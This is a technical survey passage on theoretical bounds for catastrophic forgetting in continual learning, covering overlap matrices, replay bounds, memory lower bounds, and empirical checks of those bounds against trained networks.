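With limited memory, the learner has to decide which directions to protect. Doan, Bennani and colleagues (2020), in *A Theoretical Analysis of Catastrophic Forgetting through the NTK Overlap Matrix*, derive a formula that helps with this choice. Let the columns of $V_i$ be the principal directions of task $i$'s gradients, and let $S_i$ be the diagonal matrix of the corresponding singular values. The overlap matrix between an old task $i$ and a later task $j$ is

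$$O_{ij}=V_i^\top V_j,$$

and its singular values are the cosines of the principal angles between the tasks. In the kernel regime, the total squared change in the predictions on task $i$ is

$$\Big\|\sum_{j>i}S_i\,O_{ij}\,a_j\Big\|^2,$$

where $a_j$ describes the movement during task $j$ in the coordinates of $V_j$. Since the sum is inside the norm, a later task can undo the damage from an earlier one.

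When the learner projects its updates, the overlap becomes $V_i^\top\Pi V_j$. The overlap is zero if the stored directions cover everything in $V_i$. Otherwise, only the uncovered part contributes. Since $S_i$ multiplies the overlap, it makes sense to protect the directions with the largest singular values first. Doan and colleagues' method, PCA-OGD, does this by storing principal components of the gradients instead of the gradients of arbitrary examples.

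They also simplify the formula to an upper bound that sums the contributions of the later tasks. This bound led to the dispute over task similarity. As printed, it can fail when there is more than one later task. Suppose the old task has input (1, 0) and two later tasks have inputs (0.71, 0.71) and (0.71, −0.71). If each later task moves the weights by 1 along its own input, the old prediction changes by 1.41, which is 2 when squared, but the printed bound is 1. Multiplying the bound by the number of later tasks fixes this.

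Their analysis also covers a variant of GEM that always projects updates perpendicular to the gradients of the old tasks' losses. With squared loss, an example's loss gradient is its output gradient multiplied by the prediction error. The loss gradient is therefore zero for an example the model fits perfectly, so the variant protects badly learned tasks more than well learned ones. OGD does not have this problem because it stores output gradients.

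### The Ideal Continual Learner

OGD restricts the directions of movement. One can also restrict the solutions directly, as Peng, Giampouras and Vidal (2023), in *The Ideal Continual Learner*, do. Their learner starts with the set $\mathcal{K}_0$ of all permitted parameters and at each task keeps

$$\mathcal{K}_t=\arg\min_{w\in\mathcal{K}_{t-1}}\mathcal{L}_t(w),$$

the whole set of parameters that are best for task $t$ among those that were best for everything before it. It never forgets, provided that some parameters minimise every task's training loss.

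The proof is by induction. Suppose $\mathcal{K}_{t-1}$ contains exactly the parameters that minimise all earlier losses. It then includes the shared solution, which reaches the unconstrained minimum of task $t$. The constraint therefore does not raise the minimum loss on task $t$, and the parameters that remain are exactly those that minimise all $t$ losses. Training on all the data at once, with any positive weights on the tasks, gives the same set.

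Peng and colleagues argue that the learner must keep the entire set of good solutions, or equivalent information, because the next task may rule out any single stored solution while leaving others. For linear regression, the set consists of one solution plus every linear combination of the directions that the data have left undetermined, so the learner can store that solution and a basis for those directions. The basis never grows, but with a million parameters and 100 examples in the first task, it starts with almost a trillion numbers. Storing the directions that the data *have* determined takes only 100 million numbers at first, but this grows with each task. In linear regression, OGD converges to a minimiser of the same constrained problem. For deep networks, Peng and colleagues consider an exact implementation infeasible.

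The guarantee depends on the tasks sharing a solution. If a one-parameter model first sees the label 0 and then the label 1 for the same input, the ideal learner stays at 0, plain training moves to 1, and the best compromise is 0.5. When tasks share no solution, the ideal learner can fail completely at every task after the first.

For unseen data, Peng and colleagues assume bounded parameters and a loss that changes at a limited rate as the parameters change. With probability at least $1-\delta$, the ideal learner's expected loss on every task is within

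$$\zeta\Big(n,\frac\delta T\Big)=O\!\left(\sqrt{\frac{d\,\ln n\,\ln(dT/\delta)}{n}}\right)$$

of the lowest possible value for that task. For 1,000 parameters, ten tasks, a million examples per task and $\delta=0.01$, the expression is about 0.44 with all constants set to 1. The bound is small only when $n$ is much larger than $d$, and in that case a noiseless linear learner normally has nothing to forget.

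With noisy data, the tasks may share a solution in expectation but not on the training sets. Peng and colleagues therefore let each old training loss rise up to $\zeta$ above its minimum, which preserves the guarantee for every task.

They also analyse replay, or rehearsal, in which the learner trains on the current data and $s$ stored examples from each old task. Their bound on the sum of the excess losses is $\zeta(n,\delta/T)+(T-1)\,\zeta(s,\delta/T)$. Quadrupling the memory roughly halves the second term. However, the bound limits only the total, so one old task could account for almost all of the excess loss. The bound is also the same for any fixed choice of examples, so it gives no reason to select representative ones.

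### Recovery guarantees for related tasks

All these bounds treat the tasks as unrelated apart from their shared solution. Peng, Tadipatri and colleagues (2026), in *Recovery Guarantees for Continual Learning of Dependent Tasks*, use a stronger relation. The first task's inputs are random, and every later task transforms earlier inputs by a fixed but unknown rule:

$$x_t=g_t(x_1,\dots,x_{t-1}),\qquad y_t=f^\star(x_t)+\text{noise}.$$

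Permuted and rotated MNIST have inputs of this form, where the rule is a permutation or rotation. The guarantees, presented at AISTATS 2026, bound how far the learned function is from $f^\star$, which may be nonlinear.

For replay with $n_t$ stored examples from task $t$ and equal weights on the tasks, the average squared error is at most of order

$$\frac{\nu^2 d+C}{T\,\min_t n_t},$$

up to logarithms, where $\nu^2$ measures the label noise and $C$ depends on the spread of the inputs. If the learner weights each task by its number of stored examples, $T\min_t n_t$ becomes the total number of stored examples. More tasks therefore *improve* the guarantee. This may seem too good, since all the inputs derive from those of the first task, but each task brings new noisy labels for the same function, and the learner can average out the noise.

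The bound also handles tasks that look very different. If task 2 multiplies every input by $s$, this bound grows only logarithmically in $s$, while bounds based on the distance between the two distributions can grow as $s^2$. Peng, Tadipatri and colleagues say that Friedman and Meir's PAC-Bayes bound has the same weakness.

The proof requires more stored examples per task than the model has parameters. For a linear model with Gaussian inputs, a million parameters and ten tasks, this means about seven million stored examples per task, ignoring constants and further logarithms. The learner must also find a global minimum. Ordinary training of a large network falls far short of the first condition and may not meet the second.

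Two further theorems cover methods closer to practice:

- **Knowledge distillation.** The learner keeps old inputs and penalises changes in its predictions on them. The theorem gives a task that is $j$ steps old a weight of $4^{-j}$, so the guarantee for a task five steps back is about a thousand times weaker than for the current one. The factor of 4 comes from the proof and may not reflect real forgetting.
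- **Weights that depend on the data.** The replay bound still holds if the learner adjusts the task weights during training, but the largest weight may exceed the smallest by only a fraction $1/(Tn_t)$. With ten tasks and 1,000 examples each, that is 0.01%, so the weights are practically equal.

### Mutual-information bounds for replay

Wen, Gong and colleagues (2025), in *Information-Theoretic Generalization Bounds of Replay-based Continual Learning*, avoid counting parameters. They measure how much the trained weights $W$ reveal about the training data, using the mutual information $I$, which is zero when the weights and the data are independent. Suppose the learner trains on $n$ current examples, $D_T$, and a randomly chosen buffer $M$ of $m$ old examples. Their first bound on the generalisation gap is

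$$\mathbb{E}_M\sqrt{\frac{2\sigma^2}{m+n}\,I(W;M,D_T)},$$

where $\sigma$ limits how widely the loss varies. For a fixed amount of information, a larger buffer lowers the bound as $1/\sqrt{m+n}$.

However, Wen and colleagues prove that the information grows at least as fast as $m+n$, so the bound is lowest with a single stored example. They interpret this as support for small buffers, but I don't think it is. They assume that the choice of stored examples is independent of the trained weights, but a replay learner's weights depend on which examples it stored. The proof therefore compares ways of analysing one trained model, and gives little evidence about what happens when a learner stores more examples.

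With nothing stored, the bound reduces to $\sqrt{2\sigma^2I(W;D_T)/n}$. This has no term for the old tasks, and it can be zero even when the model forgets them completely. Suppose the input is always 1 in both tasks, but the label is always 0 in task 1 and always 1 in task 2. The final parameter is always 1, so the mutual information and the bound are both zero. The training loss on task 2 is also zero, but the average expected loss over both tasks is 0.5.

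The bound fails here because Wen and colleagues weight all tasks equally when they define the gap, while the learner trains only on task 2. A small buffer causes a milder version of the same problem. With five tasks, 10,000 current examples and 400 stored ones, the old tasks make up 80% of the target but only 4% of the training loss. The standard argument holds for the mixture of tasks that the learner trains on, but it doesn't show that the learner still performs well on old tasks.

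The information in the first bound can also be infinite when training is deterministic, so Wen and colleagues derive versions based on losses. They draw examples in pairs and flip a coin to decide which one in each pair the learner trains on. If the result of the flip can be inferred from the model's losses on the pair, the model has overfitted. The mutual information between the losses and the coin flips bounds the gap, and it is practical to estimate because both are low-dimensional.

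The experiments split MNIST and CIFAR-10 into five tasks of two classes each, with three runs per setting. They used a small convolutional network trained on MNIST and a pretrained residual network fine-tuned on CIFAR-10. The loss-based bounds stayed informative, fell as the number of training examples rose and followed the measured generalisation gap, even when some MNIST labels were wrong. A small buffer gave a similar gap to a larger one. The experiments did not measure forgetting, and computing the bounds required held-out examples. The results show that the bounds can describe a trained model's generalisation gap, but a learner could not use them to predict forgetting in advance.

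The order of tasks can matter even if the learner stores all past data. *Provable Effects of Data Replay in Continual Learning* (2026) analyses full replay in a setting where each task mixes a useful signal with noise. In this setting, learning the tasks with stronger signals first helps the model learn those with weaker signals and can prevent forgetting.

### Replay can increase forgetting

Storing some of an old task's data can cause more forgetting than storing none, even when the data are noiseless and the tasks share a solution. For example, suppose a model has three parameters, all starting at zero. Task 1 has inputs (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0), both with label 0, so the initial parameters already fit it. Task 2 has the input (2, 1, 1) with label 1. The parameters (0, 0, 1) fit both tasks. At task 2, the learner moves to the nearest parameters that fit the new example and any stored ones.

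| Stored from task 1 | Parameters after task 2 | Loss on task 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | (0.33, 0.17, 0.17) | 0.139 |
| First example | (0, 0.5, 0.5) | 0.250 |
| Second example | (0.4, 0, 0.2) | 0.160 |
| Both examples | (0, 0, 1) | 0 |

Storing either example alone increases forgetting, while storing both eliminates it. Without replay, the learner fits task 2 mainly by raising the first parameter, because the new input is largest in that coordinate. Replaying the first example prevents this, so the second parameter has to rise more, which increases the error on the example the learner did not store. The final parameters are still closer to the joint solution than they would be without replay.

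An illustrative example needs at least three parameters when the learner fits everything exactly. With two parameters, a task that leaves any direction unconstrained constrains only one direction, so storing a single example with a nonzero input preserves the whole task.

In the three-parameter model, if task 2's input points in a uniformly random direction and its label still agrees with the joint solution, replaying one example increases the loss on task 1 about 59% of the time. The average loss still falls slightly, from 0.133 to 0.125, because the decreases are larger on average than the increases. A guarantee for replay therefore needs either enough stored data or an average over tasks.

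### Hardness and perfect memory

Some results apply to any continual learning algorithm. In *Optimal Continual Learning has Perfect Memory and is NP-hard*, Knoblauch, Husain and Diethe (2020) describe a learner by its current parameters and whatever else it carries from one task to the next. Parameters are acceptable for a task if they meet a yes-or-no criterion, such as a training loss below some threshold. An optimal learner's parameters are always acceptable for every task so far.

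They show that an optimal continual learner must solve a problem at least as hard as deciding whether two sets of acceptable parameters intersect. If those sets can be any polytope (a shape with flat sides), optimal continual learning is therefore NP-hard, meaning at least as hard as every problem whose solutions a computer can check quickly.

Their example is a linear model that must predict every label to within a fixed tolerance, which does give polytopes. But finding parameters that meet a list of such conditions is a linear programme, solvable in polynomial time, so the example would not be hard for a learner that kept its data. The hardness seems to depend on how the learner represents the sets, or on more complicated models. Peng, Giampouras and Vidal also point out that assuming a shared solution avoids the problem of deciding whether one exists.

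The second theorem concerns memory. Two parameter settings are equivalent if no possible task can distinguish them. An optimal learner must be able to reconstruct at least one member of every equivalence class that is still acceptable for all tasks so far. This is because a future task might accept only one class, and to know whether any parameters satisfy all the tasks, the learner must know whether the old tasks ruled out that class.

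A learner can have perfect memory in this sense without storing every example. If the acceptable values of a model's only parameter are those between 0 and 1, storing the two endpoints is enough. In noiseless linear regression, it is enough to store one solution and a basis for the directions that the data determine, however many examples there were. Knoblauch and colleagues use the theorem to explain why replay usually outperforms methods that only penalise changes to the parameters. This explanation is plausible, but real replay buffers fall far short of perfect memory, so the theorem does not explain how well they work.

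The theorem also relies on a requirement that the learner detect when no joint solution exists. Ordinary training has no such requirement, and most bounds on forgetting assume a joint solution exists.

### Memory that grows with the number of tasks

Chen, Papadimitriou and Peng (2022), in *Memory Bounds for Continual Learning*, prove that memory can still be a bottleneck when a perfect joint solution is guaranteed. Their learner sees $T$ classification tasks once each and may draw unlimited examples during a task, but it can carry only a limited number of bits to the next one. At the end, it must have an error of at most $\varepsilon$ on *every* task. Let $v$ be the VC dimension of the class of possible labelling rules, a standard measure of its complexity, and let $b$ be the number of bits needed to write down one input. For some classes, any learner needs at least on the order of

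$$\frac{T\,v\,b}{\varepsilon}$$

bits of memory. Learning a single task takes roughly $v/\varepsilon$ examples, so this is about the cost of keeping a full training set for each task. In the worst case, no method does much better than that.

A simplified version of their construction shows why. A catalogue has $T$ sections, each with $v$ shelves, and every shelf has $Tv$ places. Task $i$ reveals one secret place on each shelf of section $i$ and gives it the label 1. A final task then returns to one section and gives the label 0 to half of the other places on each of its shelves. Until that point, the rule "everything is 1" fits all the data. Afterwards, the learner has to tell the secret places in that section from the others. Because it could not have known which section the final task would return to, it must either have kept information about all $Tv$ secret places or record which places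 had the label 0, which also takes on the order of $Tv$ bits.

Chen and colleagues turn this into a proof with three people who pass messages. Alice has the early tasks, Bob has the last one, and Charlie must label a test example using only Bob's message. Charlie is needed because the final predictor must itself fit in the learner's memory. An earlier bound by Knoblauch and colleagues was only of order $vb$ and covered only *proper* learners, whose final predictor must belong to the original class of rules.

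The theorem applies to ordinary neural network training, since the weights count as memory. A network with a million 32-bit weights has 32 million bits of memory. For $T=100$, $v=100$, $b=1000$ and $\varepsilon=0.01$, the lower bound is about a billion bits, ignoring constants, so such a network could not succeed on the hardest class, though real tasks may be much easier. The theorem is consistent with the $1/k$ guarantee for linear regression in random order because that guarantee bounds an average over tasks and orders. In the theorem's setting, an adversary chooses the last task and the model must do well on all tasks.

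Because the weights count as memory, a model can also replay old data without storing examples. In a toy experiment in *Forgetting in Language Models* (2026), replaying the model's own outputs eliminated forgetting. In the paper's more realistic experiments, a penalty for changing predictions on the replay data reduced forgetting the most, with both real and self-generated data. Forgetting also depended on the model's capacity, the amount of data and the learning rates. Self-generated replay can preserve only what the weights still contain, so it doesn't avoid the memory bound.

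Going through the tasks several times does. With $c$ passes, Chen and colleagues give an algorithm that needs about

$$\Big(\frac T\varepsilon\Big)^{2/c}v\,b$$

bits, up to factors that are polynomial in $c$ and $\ln(T/\varepsilon)$. For 100 tasks and $\varepsilon=0.01$, the multiplier in front of $vb$ is 10,000 in the single-pass lower bound. It falls to 100 with four passes and below 2 with 37, leaving out those extra factors.

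The algorithm is a form of boosting. On each pass it learns a rough rule from a small sample weighted towards the examples its earlier rules got wrong, and the final predictor takes a majority vote of these rules. The learner can recompute the weights from its stored rules whenever a task returns, so it does not have to store individual examples. A majority vote usually lies outside the original class of rules. Chen and colleagues prove that proper learners, whose predictor must belong to that class, still need memory of order $Tvb/(c^3\varepsilon)$, up to logarithmic factors, so extra passes help them much less.

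## Comparison with the training of real networks

Experimenters can check whether a trained network meets a bound's assumptions, whether forgetting rises and falls with the bound, and whether the bound's value is close to the forgetting they measure. A bound can pass one of these tests and fail the others. For example, a bound of a million times the number of tasks would rise with forgetting in many experiments, but its value would be too large to be useful. Most of the experiments below test whether forgetting and the bound change in the same direction.

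### Do trained networks meet the assumptions?

Most of the worst-case bounds assume that one set of parameters fits all the training data. *Convergence of Continual Learning in Homogeneous Deep Networks* calls this a much milder requirement for deep networks than for linear models, because a sufficiently expressive network can fit any finite dataset. This argument concerns only what a network could represent. Benchmarks that split an image dataset by class rarely contain the conflicting labels that would make a joint fit impossible.

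Sequential training can end far from a solution that works well on all tasks, even when one exists. In *Continual Learning in the Presence of Repetition*, Hemati, Pellegrini and colleagues (2024) trained a small residual network on all of CIFAR-100 at once and reached a test accuracy of 65.1%. When the same network learned 20 groups of five classes one after another, its final test accuracy was 1.7%.

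Many bounds also assume that the learner trains on each task to convergence, so that the gradient of its loss is zero at the end. Kwapong (2026), in *Does Learning Order Explain Forgetting?*, measured how much gradient remains in small networks that learned one two-class image task and then another. In networks with mean accuracies of 97–99% on the first task, the gradient left over from that task was 2–7% of the length of the new task's gradient. In a convolutional network that reached 78%, the figure was 94% when each task had its own outputs and 38% when the tasks shared them.

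A small leftover gradient matters because its effect grows in proportion to the distance the weights move, while the effect of curvature grows with the square of that distance. After 20 steps on the new task, the leftover gradient accounted for 25–35% of the estimated change in the old loss in the well-trained networks with separate outputs. It accounted for 10–12% with shared outputs, where the weights moved further.

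None of these experiments measured the distance to a joint solution, which sets the scale of the universal bounds. Movement away from the initial weights gives an indirect check. A linear learner that projects onto each task's solutions stays within $2\|w^\star\|$ of its starting point, because its distance to $w^\star$ never grows. *Class-Incremental Learning with Repetition* (Hemati, Cossu and colleagues, 2023) tracked the weights of a residual network over a long stream of image tasks with recurring classes. The early blocks soon stopped moving away from their initial weights, but the last two kept moving at a roughly constant rate. If that continued, their distance from the initial weights would eventually exceed any fixed limit. In the linear theory of classification, the weights grow only logarithmically.

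Results from the neural tangent kernel regime assume that the weights move very little. In *On the Diminishing Returns of Width for Continual Learning*, Guha and Lakshman (2024) divided the change in a layer's weights by the layer's largest singular value before training, and fitted this ratio to $\gamma W^{-\beta}$, where $W$ is the width. Under gradient descent in the kernel limit, $\beta$ would be ½. They found that $\beta$ was 0.31 on Rotated MNIST and 0.12 on Fashion-MNIST, a set of clothing images. With their fitted constants, the ratio at a width of 65,536 is 0.0004 for Rotated MNIST but 0.66 for Fashion-MNIST, which is not a small movement.

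Networks may behave more simply later in training. Hemati, Cossu and colleagues took pairs of checkpoints ten tasks apart and tested the weights on the straight line between them. Moving along this line greatly reduced accuracy on the older task early in the stream, but only slightly late in the stream. This is consistent with a well-behaved loss surface, which is a weaker property than linearity.

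### Repetition and long sequences

The theory predicts that forgetting declines when tasks repeat in a cycle or arrive in random order. In *Challenging Common Assumptions about Catastrophic Forgetting* (2022), Lesort, Ostapenko and colleagues tested the cyclic case. They trained a network to convergence on one pair of MNIST digits after another, in a fixed sequence that they repeated many times. The network showed no accumulated knowledge after a single pass, but its accuracy over all ten digits rose as the cycle repeated.

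They then drew the classes in each task at random, for 500 tasks on MNIST and two similar datasets and for 1,000 tasks on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet. The learner used SGD without momentum and ignored the outputs for classes absent from the current task, a modification that most of the theory omits. Test accuracy over all classes rose on all six datasets. The CIFAR-100 tasks had five classes each, which allows about 75 million tasks, so the network almost certainly never saw a task twice. The bounds for random draws cover this case because they do not depend on the number of distinct tasks.

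In another CIFAR-100 experiment, each class had its own probability of being in a task, and how often a class returned strongly affected accuracy. The table gives accuracy over the last 100 of 1,000 tasks for the narrowest network and one 16 times as wide.

| Chance that a task includes the class | Expected appearances in 1,000 tasks | Accuracy, narrowest | Accuracy, widest |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 to 1 | 100 to 1,000 | 41.4% | 45.9% |
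| 0.01 to 0.1 | 10 to 100 | 15.4% | 32.0% |
| 0.001 to 0.01 | 1 to 10 | 0.2% | 1.6% |
| 0.0001 to 0.001 | below 1 | 0.0% | 0.0% |

The linear theory predicts this ordering, since its guarantee for a single task depends on how many times the task has appeared. The last row is weak evidence about forgetting, because the network probably never trained on most of those classes.

With two CIFAR-10 classes per task, more passes over each task's data improved accuracy up to a point and then reduced it. The best number of passes therefore balanced learning the current task against forgetting the others. Most of the theory leaves no such choice because it assumes training on each task continues to convergence.

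Hemati, Cossu and colleagues compared plain fine-tuning with replay over 500 stages of CIFAR-100. Most classes first appeared early in the stream and then had a 20% chance of returning at each stage. Replay used 2,000 stored images. Its lead over fine-tuning shrank from about 25 percentage points at stage 100 to 7 at stage 500. A $1/k$ rate would have reduced the lead to 5 points, which is close to the measured value. However, two measurements cannot establish a rate, and a lead in accuracy is only a rough measure of forgetting.

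Bounds on average forgetting allow a model to do well on average but very poorly on rare classes, and this happened in other runs. When 10% of the classes had a 10% chance of returning and the rest were present at every stage, fine-tuning reached 58.0% accuracy over all classes but 5.0% on those absent from the current stage. Replay with extra storage for rare classes raised these figures to 60.8% and 52.2%.

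Repetition helped much less in short streams. In the 2023 competition that Hemati, Pellegrini and colleagues describe, networks learned from 50 stages of 2,000 CIFAR-100 images, with classes recurring at different rates. Plain fine-tuning ended at 7.8% accuracy on average, compared with 1.7% on the benchmark without repetition. The streams also differed in length and in how they grouped the classes, so this was not a controlled comparison.

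The competition also showed that the ranking of methods can depend on whether the task order includes repetition. With repetition, replay with 2,000 stored images scored 21.9%, far below the finalists' 40.9–62.8%. Without repetition, it scored 25.4%, slightly above the best finalist tested, which scored 24.3%.

A network may also retain knowledge that its loss does not reflect. Lesort and colleagues trained a network on a sequence in which one CIFAR-100 task recurred every five tasks, separated by unrelated tasks with scrambled pixels. Accuracy on the recurring task collapsed between visits, but after a single pass of retraining it was higher on later visits than on earlier ones. Bounds on forgetting concern the loss before any retraining, so they do not account for this retained knowledge.

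### Task similarity and the placement of boundaries

Ramasesh, Dyer and Raghu found in 2020 that image classifiers forgot most when the tasks were of intermediate similarity, which matches the two-task formula. According to Cao and colleagues, Lee, Goldt and Saxe derived the same pattern a year later for networks that learn to imitate another network. But in Cao and colleagues' own experiments, forgetting rose steadily as the tasks became less alike.

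Part of the disagreement may come from how similarity was measured in each experiment. Cao and colleagues used the number of shared classes for CIFAR-100 and the number of reshuffled pixels for MNIST, not principal angles. Model size may matter too, since Goldfarb and colleagues saw a clearer peak in wide networks than in narrow ones.

Similarity also depends on where the experimenter divides the data into tasks. Korte, Bedhotiya and colleagues (2026), in *Implicit Assumptions About Tasks in Continual Learning*, distinguish the stream of data, the "cut" that divides it into tasks, and the learner. Neighbouring stretches of a stream may look alike in a coarse cut and different in a fine one. Measures such as the overlap of two tasks' gradients also depend on the network, so "high similarity" can mean different things in different studies.

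The demonstration used a student network that learned to copy a smaller teacher network. The teacher's weights drifted along a fixed path, which was divided into 5, 10 or 50 tasks while the total amount of training stayed constant. With more tasks, the student ended with higher errors on the parts of the path least like its end and lower errors on the parts most like it. Reversing the path reversed this pattern, and shuffling the tasks removed any link between a task's position and how well the student retained it. Errors were higher on a longer path, along which the teacher changed more. These results come from one small synthetic problem and are averaged over five initialisations.

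Cutting the same data into ten times as many tasks makes a bound of the form $C/k$ ten times smaller. Much of this apparent improvement comes from dividing the total error by a larger number, because the squared errors over all the training data add up to at most $C$ under either cut, if the largest singular value of the tasks stays the same. The guarantee for random orders also requires shuffling the smaller tasks themselves, so dividing each of ten shuffled tasks into ten consecutive parts does not meet its conditions.

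Korte and colleagues found that standard benchmarks leave many of these choices open. Researchers run Split CIFAR-100 with 2 to 50 classes per task and usually draw a new grouping and order for each run. None of the benchmarks reviewed varied how abruptly the data change while holding fixed how the experience is spread over time. Korte and colleagues also cite a 2026 study by Filat and colleagues in which moving the task boundaries changed measured forgetting, even though the stream, model and training budget stayed the same.

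### Width and depth

Worst-case bounds that do not depend on the number of parameters do not predict how width affects forgetting. Lin and colleagues' exact formula predicts that very wide linear models forget little, largely because they learn little. For trained networks, however, *Architecture Matters in Continual Learning* (2022) reports that widening reduced forgetting and raised final average accuracy across the architectures it tested, so a failure to learn cannot explain the reduced forgetting.

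Extra depth did not have the same effect. When fully connected networks grew from two layers to eight, they became only slightly better at learning new tasks, forgot more and had lower average accuracy. *Wide Neural Networks Forget Less Catastrophically* (2021) compares residual networks with about 1.6 to 1.7 million parameters each on Split CIFAR-100:

| Network | Forgetting | Average accuracy | Accuracy when trained on all tasks together |
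|---|---|---|---|
| 10 layers, width factor 4 | 33.8 | 53.8 | 83.4 |
| 28 layers, width factor 2 | 37.1 | 46.6 | 83.6 |

Both networks could learn the full set of tasks equally well, so the difference came from sequential training. The gap in forgetting is not much larger than the reported variation of 2.2 to 2.5 points, but the gap in accuracy is clearer.

Guha and Lakshman derived a bound that reproduces both trends. For a network with $L$ layers, the expected change in its output on an old input after $s$ further tasks is at most of order

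$$s\,L\,2^L\,B\,\gamma\,W^{-\beta},$$

where $B$ combines the length of the input, the norms of the layers and the steepness of the activations. The full version also covers networks that use only a random subset of units for each task. It assumes that each task changes the weights by a relative amount of at most $\gamma W^{-\beta}$, then adds up the effect on the output layer by layer.

Under this bound, each increase in width helps less than the last. Halving the bound requires a network about nine times as wide with the exponent for Rotated MNIST, and about 320 times as wide with the exponent for Fashion-MNIST. Earlier experiments had stopped at a width of around 2,000, where the improvement still looked roughly linear. Guha and Lakshman tested widths up to 65,536 on four image datasets and found the predicted diminishing returns. They also report rough agreement with their predictions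 for depth and the number of tasks.

The bound and the experiments agree on width partly because the bound takes its dependence on width from an assumption about how far the weights move. The experiments confirm that forgetting follows this movement, but they don't explain why the weights of wide networks move less. Lesort and colleagues found no clear diminishing returns over their smaller range of widths. For classes with a 1–10% chance of appearing, four successive doublings of width raised accuracy by 2.8, 4.1, 4.1 and 5.6 points.

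The numerical value of the bound is much less convincing. For a two-layer network of width 65,536 and the Fashion-MNIST constants, one further task gives a bound of about $5B$, ignoring constant factors. Two networks with the same layer norms cannot differ by more than $2B$, so the bound is uninformative in this case. The problem gets worse with depth, since going from 10 to 28 layers multiplies $L2^L$ by more than 700,000, while forgetting in the two residual networks above differed by about 10%. The theorem does not cover residual networks, but the comparison suggests how strongly the bound can exaggerate the effect of depth.

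The bound also grows with every further task. It therefore cannot describe the long streams in which recurring classes improved accuracy.

### The curvature estimate

Curvature gives a more direct estimate for a network that has already been trained. Mirzadeh, Pascanu and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding the Role of Training Regimes in Continual Learning*, approximate the first task's loss $\mathcal{L}_1$ by a quadratic around the weights $w_1$ reached at the end of its training. If the gradient there is zero and the second task moves the weights by $\Delta w$, then

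$$\mathcal{L}_1(w_1+\Delta w)-\mathcal{L}_1(w_1)\approx\tfrac12\,\Delta w^\top H\,\Delta w\le\tfrac12\,\lambda_{\max}\|\Delta w\|^2.$$

Here $H$ is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of $\mathcal{L}_1$, and $\lambda_{\max}$ is its largest eigenvalue. The first step is an approximation, so the result is an estimate and not a guaranteed bound. For linear regression the loss is quadratic, so the approximation is exact.

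The bound is tight only if the weights move along the direction of greatest curvature. Suppose a network has a million weights, and its Hessian has 100 eigenvalues of 10 and the rest are zero. If the weights move a distance of 1, the bound on forgetting is 5, while movement in a random direction would cause forgetting of 0.0005 on average. Mirzadeh and colleagues therefore expect the bound to be loose in large networks, where the sum of all the eigenvalues may matter more than the largest one.

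Training on a new task does not move the weights in a random direction, though. Kwapong measured the cosine between the new task's gradient and that gradient multiplied by the old task's Hessian. The cosine was 0.59–0.62 in the well-trained networks, whereas a random direction in the million-weight example would give about 0.01. The new task's gradient therefore lay largely along directions in which the old loss curves steeply. The estimate may be tighter than the argument from random directions suggests, at least in small networks.

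Mirzadeh and colleagues tested the estimate on Rotated MNIST and Permuted MNIST. They trained networks with different learning rates, batch sizes and random seeds, with or without dropout (which randomly switches off units during training). All the networks had about 90% accuracy on the second task, so a failure to learn that task could not explain low forgetting. The measured $\lambda_{\max}\|\Delta w\|^2$ correlated strongly with forgetting on both benchmarks. This supports the prediction that forgetting rises with the estimate, but does not show that the estimate is close to the actual amount of forgetting.

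Another experiment varied the training method separately for each of two Permuted MNIST tasks, using either a "stable" method, which favours low-curvature solutions, or a "plastic" method, which does not.

| Method for task 1 | Method for task 2 | Forgetting of task 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Stable | Stable | 1.6 |
| Stable | Plastic | 4.8 |
| Plastic | Stable | 12.5 |
| Plastic | Plastic | 19.4 |

The method for task 1 made the larger difference, as one would expect if the curvature of the old task matters. The method for task 2 mattered too, probably because it affects how far the weights move. If training stops once the loss is within $\varepsilon$ of its minimum, a flat minimum lets the weights stop further from that minimum, possibly nearer the old weights. This advantage disappears if the learner trains to convergence. The stable method changed both curvature and movement, so the experiment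 cannot fully separate their effects.

Kwapong's more recent tests support the use of curvature. In the well-trained networks, the curvature term measured early in the second task had a rank correlation of 0.47 to 0.87 with later forgetting, where 1 would mean that the term puts all runs in the right order. The correlation fell to 0.17 for the poorly trained convolutional network with separate outputs, because the leftover gradient, which the estimate omits, caused more than half of the forgetting.

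### Predicting forgetting from the effect of order

Training on A and then B usually leads to different weights from training on B and then A. Let $g_A$ and $g_B$ be the gradients of the two losses, and $H_A$ and $H_B$ their Hessians. One small gradient step of size $\eta$ on each task, taken in the two possible orders, gives results that differ by

$$\eta^2\,(H_B\,g_A-H_A\,g_B)$$

plus terms of order $\eta^3$. The difference arises because the first step changes the gradient that the second step uses. The expression in brackets is the *Lie bracket* of the two gradient fields. In 2023, Benoit Dherin conjectured that it may be linked to catastrophic forgetting.

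The link is exact in a simple case of linear regression, where two tasks have one example each, both of length 1, and their solution lines in a plane meet at an angle $\theta$. If the loss has a factor of ½ and the initial error has length 1, the length of the bracket is $\cos\theta\sin\theta$. This is also the farthest the learner can end up from task 1's solutions after fitting both tasks. The bracket is zero only at 0° and 90°, the two angles at which the model forgets nothing, whatever the labels.

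Kwapong tested the conjecture on networks trained for hundreds of steps per task. Five two-class tasks from each dataset gave 20 ordered pairs (A, B), and five random seeds gave 100 runs per setting. When training on A ended, the learner discarded A's data and kept its weights, A's gradient, and the 20 largest eigenvalues of A's Hessian with their eigenvectors. It used these to estimate the bracket during the first 20 steps, or about 5%, of training on B.

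The table gives rank correlations with eventual forgetting. "EWC" is the elastic weight consolidation penalty, used here only to predict forgetting. "Retest" is the early change in A's training loss, and measuring it requires the old data.

| Networks | Separate outputs: bracket | EWC | Retest | Shared outputs: bracket | EWC | Retest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.81 | 0.58 | 0.81 | 0.40 | 0.59 | 0.81 |
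| Fashion-MNIST | 0.70 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.78 | 0.79 | 0.81 |
| CIFAR-10, pretrained features | 0.76 | 0.35 | 0.68 | 0.46 | 0.84 | 0.84 |
| CIFAR-10, small convolutional network | −0.12 | 0.22 | 0.31 | 0.30 | 0.47 | 0.78 |

With separate outputs, forgetting was slow and averaged about 1% of accuracy in the first three rows. The bracket predicted this forgetting better than EWC did, and at least as well as retesting. Retesting probably did worse on two datasets because so little forgetting had happened after 20 steps. With shared outputs, average forgetting was 19–35%, and the weights soon moved too far for the stored summary to describe A's loss. Storing 50 or 100 eigenvalues instead of 20 barely helped.

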